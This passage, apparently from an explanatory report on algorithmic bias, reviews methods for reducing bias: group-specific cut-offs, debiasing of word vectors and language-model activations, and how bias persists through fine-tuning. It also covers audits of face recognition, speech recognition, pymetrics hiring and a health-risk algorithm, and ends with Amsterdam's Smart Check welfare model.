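All the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps remained when they removed phrases praising diversity that came from Meta's careers page. In Singapore, by contrast, separate scoring favoured men in all four ethnic groups. Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés that had no names but mentioned a college, and models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges. This is evidence against the idea that post-training taught models to favour disadvantaged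 groups only when a name reveals the group. Whatever the reason, an employer can't assume that a model will be biased against the groups that usually face discrimination.

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of anti-bias prompts on four open-weight models. Some helped in particular cases, but none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

### Separate cut-offs for each group

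An organisation can also leave the model unchanged and give each group its own cut-off score, the approach that Cruz and Hardt found hard to beat. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to set the cut-offs.

Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores above 60. That includes 80 per cent of the white applicants who would repay, but only 50 per cent of the Black applicants who would. If 80 per cent of the Black applicants who would repay score above 45, lowering the cut-off to 45 for Black applicants gives applicants of both races who would repay the same chance of a loan. Hardt and colleagues call this condition *equal opportunity*.

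A stricter rule, *equalised odds*, also requires the lender to approve the same share of people who won't repay in each group. Suppose that, with one cut-off for each group, the lender approves 30 per cent of unreliable white applicants and 40 per cent of unreliable Black applicants, because the score is less accurate for Black applicants. Moving these cut-offs can't always satisfy both requirements. The lender can use two cut-offs for white applicants and toss a weighted coin for anyone who scores between them, with the cut-offs and weighting set so that the two groups' error rates match. This is a form of levelling down, because it narrows the gap by making decisions about white applicants less accurate.

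Hardt and colleagues estimated what each rule would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups.

| Rule | What is the same for every race | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable cut-off for each race | Chance of repayment at the cut-off | 100% |
| One cut-off for everyone | The cut-off | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Share of reliable borrowers approved | 92.8% |
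| Equalised odds | Shares of reliable and of unreliable borrowers approved | 80.2% |
| Equal selection | Share of all applicants approved | 69.8% |

These figures depend on the researchers' assumption that a loan is profitable only if the borrower has at least an 82 per cent chance of keeping up with all their debts, so the ranking is more informative than the exact percentages.

Hardt and colleagues also argue that equal opportunity gives lenders a financial reason to collect better data about small groups for whom a score predicts poorly. Under a single cut-off, the lender turns away reliable members of such a group and loses little by doing so. Under equal opportunity, it has to approve more of the group's unreliable borrowers to reach the reliable ones, which costs it money.

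The method requires only totals for each group to set the cut-offs, and only a person's score and group to apply them. But *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) notes that the original method assumes the lender knows everyone's true group. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) describes how a bank that keeps no record of race can instead build a model to predict it from the other features.

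Separate cut-offs also mean treating two people with the same score differently because of their race, which may be illegal. In the United States, for example, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests.

Adjusting a model's outputs can't reveal why its scores are unequal. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases. In one, the score relies on a stand-in for race, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. In the other, it relies on wealth, which directly affects repayment and happens to differ between races. Many people would object more to the first, but both cases can produce the same table of scores, groups and outcomes. Their method would adjust both identically, and no test that uses only that table can distinguish them.

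### Removing gender from word vectors

Researchers first tried to edit bias out of a model's internals in *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors, and differences between vectors can capture relationships. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) reported that in vectors trained on Google News articles, the difference between "man" and "woman" was also close to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

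They looked for a single direction that represents gender. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and found the direction that best summarised the ten differences. Call it *g*, with length 1. For a word such as "nurse", which should be neutral, they replaced its vector *w* with

*w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*,

and rescaled the result to length 1. The product *w* · *g* measures how far the word leans towards "she" or "he", and subtracting (*w* · *g*)*g* removes exactly that part.

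In a simplified example, each word's vector has two numbers, and the first represents gender. "Nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), "receptionist" is (0.5, 0.87) and "captain" is (−0.6, −0.8). After the edit, "nurse" and "receptionist" are both (0, 1) and "captain" is (0, −1). None of them is closer to "she" than to "he". But "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain", so anyone who can locate one stereotypically female job can find the others near it.

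In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that word vectors edited to remove gender bias still contain much of it. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half male and half female, and used an algorithm to sort the edited vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender bias 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent before the edit. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 edited vectors, and it correctly predicted the original gender bias of 88.9 per cent of 4,000 other words, down from 98.3 per cent before the edit. Vectors that other researchers had trained from scratch to keep gender separate had much the same problem.

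Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed such *indirect bias*, and their edit reduced some of it. Before the edit, "receptionist" and "waitress" were among the five occupations most closely associated with softball as opposed to football. Afterwards, "infielder" and "major leaguer" had replaced them, although "bookkeeper" remained.

Gonen and Goldberg's result doesn't mean that 92.5 per cent of the bias survived, because words can cluster by meaning. A method that pulled "nurse" away from "caregiver" would damage the vectors. But even if every word were equally far from "he" and "she", a program that screens résumés could learn to prefer words typical of men, and a test that defines bias the same way the edit does would not detect this.

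### Editing a language model as it runs

Karvonen and Marks applied a similar idea to language models. As a model reads a prompt, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word. Their method has four steps:

1. They run the model on invented scenarios about people from two groups, such as Black and white applicants, and average the activations for each group.
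2. They subtract one average from the other. They then divide each number by how much it normally varies, so that a few erratic ones don't dominate, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction *u*.
3. They measure where each group's average lies along *u* and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. Whenever the model runs, they replace every activation vector *v* with *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

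If the two groups' averages along *u* are 3 and 7, the midpoint is 5. Activations at 6.5 and 3.2 both move to 5, while everything unrelated to *u* stays the same. Karvonen and Marks used the midpoint because setting the value to zero, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with words, left some models unable to give valid answers. In this example, zero would be well outside the model's usual range.

The edit cut the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to below 1 point. It also worked on the résumés that revealed race only through a college, although the researchers had found the direction using explicit information about people's race and gender. The four edited models scored between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points lower on a broad test of knowledge.

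This success is compatible with the findings of Gonen and Goldberg, who tested whether gender was still recoverable. Karvonen and Marks measured decisions, and they say they weren't trying to erase every association with race or gender. A model might still associate nurses with women without using an applicant's gender to decide whom to interview.

The edit requires access to the model's activations, so an employer who rents a commercial model over the internet can't apply it. Someone must also choose the groups in advance, and the study covered only race (Black and white candidates) and gender (men and women). Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by other researchers to erase race from two smaller models. It roughly halved the bias but worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed.

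In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) looked for individual *neurons*, the units whose outputs make up part of a model's activity, rather than a direction. They raised each neuron's activity from zero to its normal level in small steps and measured how much this widened the gap between the probabilities of a stereotyped answer and its alternative. They then switched off the neurons with the largest effects. On translated versions of BBQ, the multiple-choice test with a "not enough information" option, one model's bias score fell from 0.47 to 0.07, but the scores of two others fell by only about a quarter.

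A damaged model that picked answers at random would also score about zero. The edit's effect varied between languages. English and Chinese shared more of these neurons than English and Filipino did, so developers who search for bias only in English may miss much of what affects Filipino speakers.

### What a fine-tuned model inherits

Fine-tuning a finished model permanently changes its parameters. When *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) compared ways of doing this, counterfactual data augmentation worked well on some kinds of bias but generalised poorly to others. A method that edits parameters directly greatly reduced bias but damaged the models' language ability. The paper's own method reduced bias without this damage, but the remaining bias was much higher on questions with no clear answer.

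Most firms fine-tune a model for a job other than removing bias, so they need to know whether the original model's bias will survive fine-tuning. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this with RoBERTa, an older language model. They fine-tuned it to identify people's occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments. Before fine-tuning, they reduced its bias with a projection like Bolukbasi and colleagues' or added random noise to its word vectors. They also tried a version with no pretraining.

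These changes made little difference to the finished classifiers. Even after the projection, the occupation classifier correctly identified surgeons described as "he" 1.3 times as often as surgeons described as "she". The fine-tuning data explained more of the bias. A 10 per cent increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5 per cent increase in the classifier's success with women relative to men. The projection reduced the original model's bias towards nurses by an amount associated with a change of only 0.5 per cent in that relative success.

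Balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation hardly helped, although the evidence above seems to suggest that firms should balance their own data. Deleting every comment that mentioned certain groups didn't help the pretrained toxicity classifier much either. It labelled the word "gay" on its own as toxic, and Steed and colleagues suspect that it learned this from insults in its pretraining text. The same deletion did change the pattern of bias in a classifier with no pretraining.

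In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) got better results with photographs of celebrities. They trained one model to tell men from women, to make it especially sensitive to gender, and three others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each model to recognise 11 other features, using 1,024 photographs. For seven features, starting from the gender model made the result no more biased than starting from the others. For the other four, such as earrings and bags under the eyes, the bias carried over.

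More data removed the difference. This took about 512 photographs for earrings but about 4,096 for eye bags, which are harder to see and more strongly associated with one gender. Changing the mix of photographs also reduced the bias. In one case, raising one gender's share from 20 to 30 per cent of the photographs with a feature cut the bias almost in half without reducing performance.

Sivakumar and colleagues studied models that users adapt with prompts alone. The models had to work out which of two people, such as a nurse and a surgeon, a pronoun referred to. The researchers measured each model's gender bias for 40 occupations, first from its probabilities for the next words and then from its answers to prompts. The correlation between the two measures was at least 0.94, and it stayed above 0.9 when the researchers added balanced examples to the prompt.

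A prompt can shrink the bias and still leave a high correlation. If it halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would be 1. A simple prompt cut the average bias of the largest Llama model from 22 to 10 per cent, but the pattern of which jobs the model associated with men and which with women remained. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) similarly reports that post-training generally raised the level of expertise in models' answers but hardly changed how demographic groups ranked.

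These results are easier to reconcile if a model falls back on what it learned earlier wherever its new training provides no guidance. A prompt provides very little guidance, and a few hundred photographs may not be enough for a feature that is hard to see. Deleting every mention of gay people leaves a classifier with only its old associations about them. This doesn't explain everything, because balancing the biographies should have helped. The researchers had removed only the pronouns, so words such as "mother" may still have revealed the person's gender.

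A firm with thousands of good examples should therefore worry mainly about those examples, while a firm that only writes prompts depends much more on whoever trained the model. Such a firm may benefit if its supplier reduces bias first. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) found that fine-tuning a model to reduce bias on one task could also reduce it on later tasks, without further effort to reduce bias by the people who adapted it.

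### When decisions become training data

In lending, a bank's decisions become training data for its next model, and this feedback loop can preserve a chance result indefinitely. Suppose 90 per cent of applicants in both group A and group B would repay a loan, and a bank lends to a group only if its recorded repayment rate is at least 85 per cent. The bank starts with 20 loans to each group. In group A, 18 people repay, or 90 per cent. In group B, 16 repay, or 80 per cent. A result that low would happen by chance about one time in eight.

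The bank now lends only to group A. A year later it has 1,000 more records for group A and none for group B, so however often it retrains its model, group B's recorded repayment rate stays at 80 per cent and the model gives the same answer. If the bank instead lent to 100 people in group B despite its model, about 90 would repay. The recorded rate would rise to 106 out of 120, or 88 per cent, and lending would resume. A lower cut-off for group B would also have broken this loop.

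Feedback loops can also make a bias grow. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search engine that uses word vectors to rank nearly identical web pages of computer science students. It puts John's page above Mary's because the vectors associate male names with computing. If the engine also learns from clicks, and people mostly click on the first result, John's page will soon seem even more relevant. Replacing the word vectors won't be enough then, because the click record also contains the bias.

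### Why nobody can recall released weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct it for every user at once, or switch it off. It loses that ability when it publishes the model's *weights*, another word for its parameters. People who download these files can copy them, fine-tune them and pass on the results, and the company has no list of the copies. It can publish a corrected version, withdraw the original from its website or change the licence for later releases, but none of this alters the copies on other people's computers.

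The Google News word vectors were public, so Bolukbasi and colleagues could download them, find the bias and work out an edit without asking Google. Karvonen and Marks needed open weights for the same reason. But a correction reaches only the people who install it, and an employer who downloaded a biased model before anyone found the problem may never hear about the corrected version.

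## Audits of systems in use

Researchers can test how a finished system treats people by sending it their own inputs or by obtaining records of its real decisions. Most can't retrain the system to see what would change those decisions, because companies rarely share their data or code.

### Matched inputs and real records

Economists used matched inputs to test for bias long before employers used algorithms. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with invented applications. They gave some applicants names common among white Americans and others names common among Black Americans, then compared how many replies each set received. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) explains that this design can identify a cause because only the name varies while everything relevant to the job stays fixed, so a consistent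 difference in replies must come from the name. The same reasoning applies when an algorithm evaluates the applications instead of an employer.

Matched inputs can also miss a large bias. The loan model that refused everyone from the north of the city turned down far more Black applicants than white ones. An auditor who sends it pairs of applications with different names and the same address will find no difference, because the model ignores names. The bank's records would show the gap, but not whether northerners really repay less often or whether past lenders were prejudiced against them. The records also contain nothing about people who never applied.

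Neither design shows an auditor how the developers built the system. A matched test can prove that a name changes a decision without indicating whether the model learned this from its training text, labels or raters.

The system that an auditor tests may also be only one step in a longer process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) follows candidates through several stages of recruitment at a public employment agency, and distinguishes between how a hiring tool behaves and what the whole hiring process produces. A tool might score men and women identically even though few women saw the advertisement. In 2019, Lambrecht and Tucker found that advertisements for careers in science and technology reached fewer women than men, although the advertiser had targeted both. They attributed this to other advertisers paying more to reach young women, which leads a system that buys the cheapest views to show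 the advertisements mostly to men.

### Photographs of 1,270 politicians

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a photographed face as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs contained few dark-skinned women, so the researchers made their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers called the three darkest types "darker" and the other three "lighter".

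Overall, the programs labelled between 88 and 94 per cent of the faces correctly. The table shows the percentage of each group they mislabelled in 2017, and how the worst figure had changed by August 2018.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
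| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 17.0 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21 per cent of the photographs and more than 60 per cent of each program's errors. Comparing only men with women, or only darker with lighter skin, would have hidden how high this group's error rate was. Face++, for instance, was as accurate on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men.

Photo quality was one possible explanation, since the European parliaments tended to publish sharper portraits than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately because its portraits were good and its members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but mislabelled 24 per cent of darker-skinned women. Only about 27 members were lighter-skinned women, but if the program's true error rate for them had also been 24 per cent, the chance of it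 labelling all 27 correctly would have been less than one in a thousand.

This rules out picture quality as the main cause but doesn't prove that skin colour was the cause, because the politicians in the photographs differed in much more than their skin. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go along with facial shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training data. They couldn't check this because none of the companies disclosed its training data.

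### Why the error rates fell

The 2018 figures come from a second audit with the same photographs. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and that the error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The second audit added two companies, Amazon and Kairos, whose programs mislabelled 31.4 and 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women, respectively.

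The second audit doesn't prove that the first one caused the changes at the three companies, as a commentary in Communications of the ACM accepts. The timing fits the explanation that bad publicity made them act, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so those two might have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. The second audit does prove that a large reduction was possible within months.

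The photographs were the same, so the test itself was no easier, but the companies now knew what was in it, and Buolamwini and Gebru had offered the collection for download. A company could make its program very good at well-lit portraits of politicians facing the camera without improving it much on ordinary snapshots, where Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates. The drop in error rates on this test may therefore overstate the improvement for people who encountered the programs elsewhere.

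New training data probably contributed to the improvement. Microsoft wrote in a blog post that it had changed both its training data and its testing practices. It made these changes together, and outsiders had no version of the program with only one of them, so they can't tell how much each helped.

Recognising whose face is in a picture is a different task from labelling the person's sex, and mistakes can lead to a wrongful arrest. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms. Many of them mistook two different people for the same person 10 to 100 times as often when the people were Asian or African American as when they were white. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces. This fits the idea that developers' choice of training photographs matters, though NIST tested finished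 algorithms and did not experiment with their training. The figures describe software from 2019 and earlier, so they are a poor guide to current products' error rates.

### When software mishears an applicant

Some companies use AI to transcribe answers in job interviews and then score the text for clarity, keywords or sentiment, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025). Transcription errors can therefore lower an applicant's score.

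In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested speech-recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. On average, the systems made 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. These errors could affect a program that scored applicants' interviews by giving one point for each of ten keywords. If the same error rates applied to those words, a Black applicant who said all ten would score about 6.5 on average, and a white applicant who said all ten would score about 8.

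Koenecke and colleagues also found passages in the recordings where Black and white speakers said the same phrase. The gap was just as large there, so differences in vocabulary or grammar couldn't explain it. They concluded that the fault lay in the part of each system that interprets sound. Outsiders usually can't trace a bias much closer to its source. The comparison shows which component the developers would need to retrain, but not what was wrong with its training. It also distinguishes this problem from the prejudice against written dialect that Hofmann and colleagues found in language models, which occurs even when the model receives every word correctly.

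Foreign accents cause similar problems. *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* compared how well Siri, Google Assistant and human experts understood people speaking English as a second language. The speaker's first language affected the assistants' accuracy but not the experts'. So the accents weren't simply harder to understand, at least for trained listeners. Some samples were small, and one had only 12 speakers.

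Newer audio models respond directly to a voice instead of a transcript, so they can react to who seems to be speaking as well as to what they say. *VIBE* (2026) tested such models on five open-ended tasks, using recordings of people with different accents, and measured how much the models' answers varied with the accent. On one collection of recordings, the average bias score was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed a job candidate. Models that were more biased on this collection also tended to be more biased on a second one with different accents and sentences, so the differences between models don't seem to be due to the particular recordings used.

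The low score for reviewing candidates is mildly reassuring. Developers may have trained the models to be careful when a request is obviously about hiring, as they seem to have done with direct questions about race. But the collection had only 24 speakers. Also, a model that treats accents alike when it reviews a candidate might still receive a faulty transcript from another program.

### Four million applications

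The largest audit of a hiring system, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), used records of 4.2 million job applications that 3.4 million people made between December 2018 and December 2022. Algorithms from one company, pymetrics, screened all the applications, which were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The research agreement gave the company no power to edit or veto the research.

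Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and those below 0.5 get the label "do not recommend". In total, 42 per cent of applications got this label. Positions received an average of 2,404 applications, so a person probably never looked at most of the applications with that label.

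American regulators compare groups by the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that does best. A ratio below four-fifths can prompt an investigation if it is unlikely to be due to chance. To check for chance, write *s*₁ and *s*₂ for the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the numbers of applicants, and *p* for the selection rate of both groups together. The test calculates

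*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)],

and a result further from zero than 1.96 counts as significant. Suppose a model recommends 40 of 100 Black applicants and 220 of 400 white applicants. The rates are 40 and 55 per cent, the impact ratio is 0.73, and *z* is −2.7, so the position shows *adverse impact*. With 4 out of 10 and 22 out of 40, the ratio is the same but *z* is only −0.8, which could easily be luck.

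Across all positions, pymetrics' models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, well above the limit, and researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives an example of how pooling positions can hide a problem. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, these patterns cancel out in the average.

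Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately, wherever at least 30 applicants from a group had stated their race.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Share of positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations at the best-treated group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

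These shares allow for the fact that hundreds of tests will produce some significant results by chance. Without this correction, 17.6 per cent of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. About 60 per cent of applicants gave no race, so Bommasani and colleagues had to leave out many positions and expect that their count is too low.

The games include no questions about race, and pymetrics tries to remove group differences from every model before an employer uses it. Outside researchers funded by the company had inspected seven models and found that training did include a constraint meant to do this. The gaps that remained are therefore a test, in real use, of whether a developer who tries to limit bias can do so through better choices. The constraint may well have prevented larger gaps, but there are no records of how the same models would have performed without it.

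Several choices could explain the remaining disparity. An employer whose best-known staff are mostly white may have supplied them as the 50 examples. The games may measure something that differs between groups for reasons unrelated to the job. Or a model might have treated groups equally among the people pymetrics used to check it but unequally among those who then applied. The records don't show which explanation is right, and Bommasani and colleagues couldn't see how pymetrics developed its models. They also had no independent measure of who would have done the job well, so they can't say whether a fairer model would have worked as well for the employers.

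Stanford HAI says the tools increase racial bias, but the study does not establish this because it did not compare the algorithms with people screening the same applicants. Its nearest comparison is an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who sent 83,000 invented applications to large American firms and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in about 7 per cent of positions. That figure measures the effect of a name alone, whereas the 10.6 per cent includes every difference in how people played the games.

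### Rejected by every employer at once

Because all 156 employers bought from one vendor, Bommasani and colleagues could also look for *systemic rejection*, where a person gets "do not recommend" for every position they applied to. This can happen to members of any group, so it isn't in itself a social bias, but it makes a biased model harder to escape.

Chance alone would leave some applicants rejected everywhere they applied. If every position rejected 42 per cent of applicants and the decisions were unrelated, about 3 per cent of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four (0.42⁴). In the records, 10 per cent were. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected from all ten. When Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rejection rate, they still found more systemic rejection than chance predicts, however many applications people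 made.

Pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them, so if a person plays badly one afternoon, the same results go to every employer that uses pymetrics and receives an application from that person for most of a year. Bommasani and colleagues identified 42 models that more than one employer used, which made it pointless to apply to a second employer with the same model.

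Bommasani and colleagues also looked for systemic rejection in the invented applications of Kline and colleagues, which went to 108 firms with no single vendor in common. The share rejected everywhere was almost exactly what chance predicts, which they take as a sign that centralised screening causes the excess. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing, and real applicants are not. If some people interview or play games badly, they will be rejected everywhere more often than chance predicts, even if ten employers screen them independently. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their lack of data on applicants' quality affects this finding, though it doesn't affect the one on race.

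An algorithm is useful for this kind of research because, unlike a human recruiter, it can assess people who never applied. The researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of 939 applicants, and at least 52 models recommended each person. But people don't apply for every job. When the researchers limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones they had actually faced, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1 per cent. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been unrelated. A recommendation would still only have meant that a recruiter read the person's application.

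An auditor examining any one of the 156 employers would have missed this harm, and so would a developer who checked each model carefully before release, because the harm comes from how the models overlap.

### A health program that predicted the wrong thing

One audit identified the choice responsible for a bias. American hospitals use software to pick out patients with complex illnesses for extra help, such as more time with nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used program of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital, including the software's inputs, the scores it produced and how ill the patients turned out to be.

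The software did not use race. It automatically selected patients whose scores were in the top 3 per cent. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that selecting equally sick patients of both races would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

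The bias arose because the developers had trained the software to predict the cost of each patient's care, using this label as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. But hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients have less access to care. The software predicted cost accurately for both groups, so an audit that checked its predictions only against that label would have missed the bias.

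Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same patients and features but with different labels, which most auditors can't do. When the label was total cost, 14.1 per cent of the patients the model ranked in the top 3 per cent were Black. When it was the number of active chronic illnesses, 26.7 per cent were. Only the label had changed, so this is the clearest evidence from a system in use that developers' choices determine bias.

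The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients, and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Both tests measured whom the software would select, not whether patients got better care. The new label may have a milder form of the same bias, because people who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record.

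This audit could trace the bias to a single decision because the researchers had the inputs, the scores and a separate measure of illness, and because the manufacturer was willing to try another label. Buolamwini and Gebru had only the outputs that three companies' programs gave for their photographs. Bommasani and colleagues had millions of real decisions but no measure of who could do the job. With such limited access, an auditor can show that a bias exists and check a year later whether it has shrunk, but usually has to rely on the developer to explain its cause.

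## Case reports of developers trying to remove bias

Auditors who test a finished system rarely learn what its developers tried before release. Journalists sometimes find out from former employees, public records or a company's apology. The fullest account comes from Amsterdam, which spent years trying to build a fair model for checking welfare applications and then let reporters examine it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

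Amsterdam had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits and had falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Reporters from the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the magazine MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated Amsterdam's model, Smart Check. They tell the story in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and explain their calculations in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how they tested the model. Privacy law stopped the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters sent their tests to officials, who ran them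 on the real data and returned totals. The reporters had to trust these totals, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model to do the first screening instead, so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of investigations would find errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

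Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that makes it fairly easy to see how each feature affects a score. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged case was worth investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would decide.

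The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, did not. The city used fewer features and dropped age at the council's urging, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that checking everyone by algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the council's input as valuable, though the city didn't follow its main advice.

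### Choosing a measure of fairness

The reporters obtained the city's original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. "Blameless" here means the application did not warrant an investigation.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants who were blameless and flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
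| Share of flagged applicants who were blameless | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. As with COMPAS, the groups' base rates differed, so no adjustment could equalise every measure unless the predictions were nearly perfect. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups.

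This choice has a drawback. The table implies that 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch ones warranted an investigation, which leaves fewer blameless people in the non-Dutch group. If the model had wrongly flagged 15 per cent of each group, the city would have met its goal, but a blameless Dutch applicant would have had a 28 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 37 per cent for a blameless non-Dutch applicant.

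### Reweighing and the live pilot

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14 per cent more often than women. The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

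The team then reweighted the training data so that non-Western nationality was no longer correlated with needing an investigation. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look. The city wrote in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

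Some gaps had grown, however. Lighthouse Reports found that the model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that reweighing made this worse. The city replied that it hadn't looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

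In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications over about three months. The table shows which groups each process wrongly flagged more often.

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in testing | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighed model, in testing | About equal | Men |
| Reweighed model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

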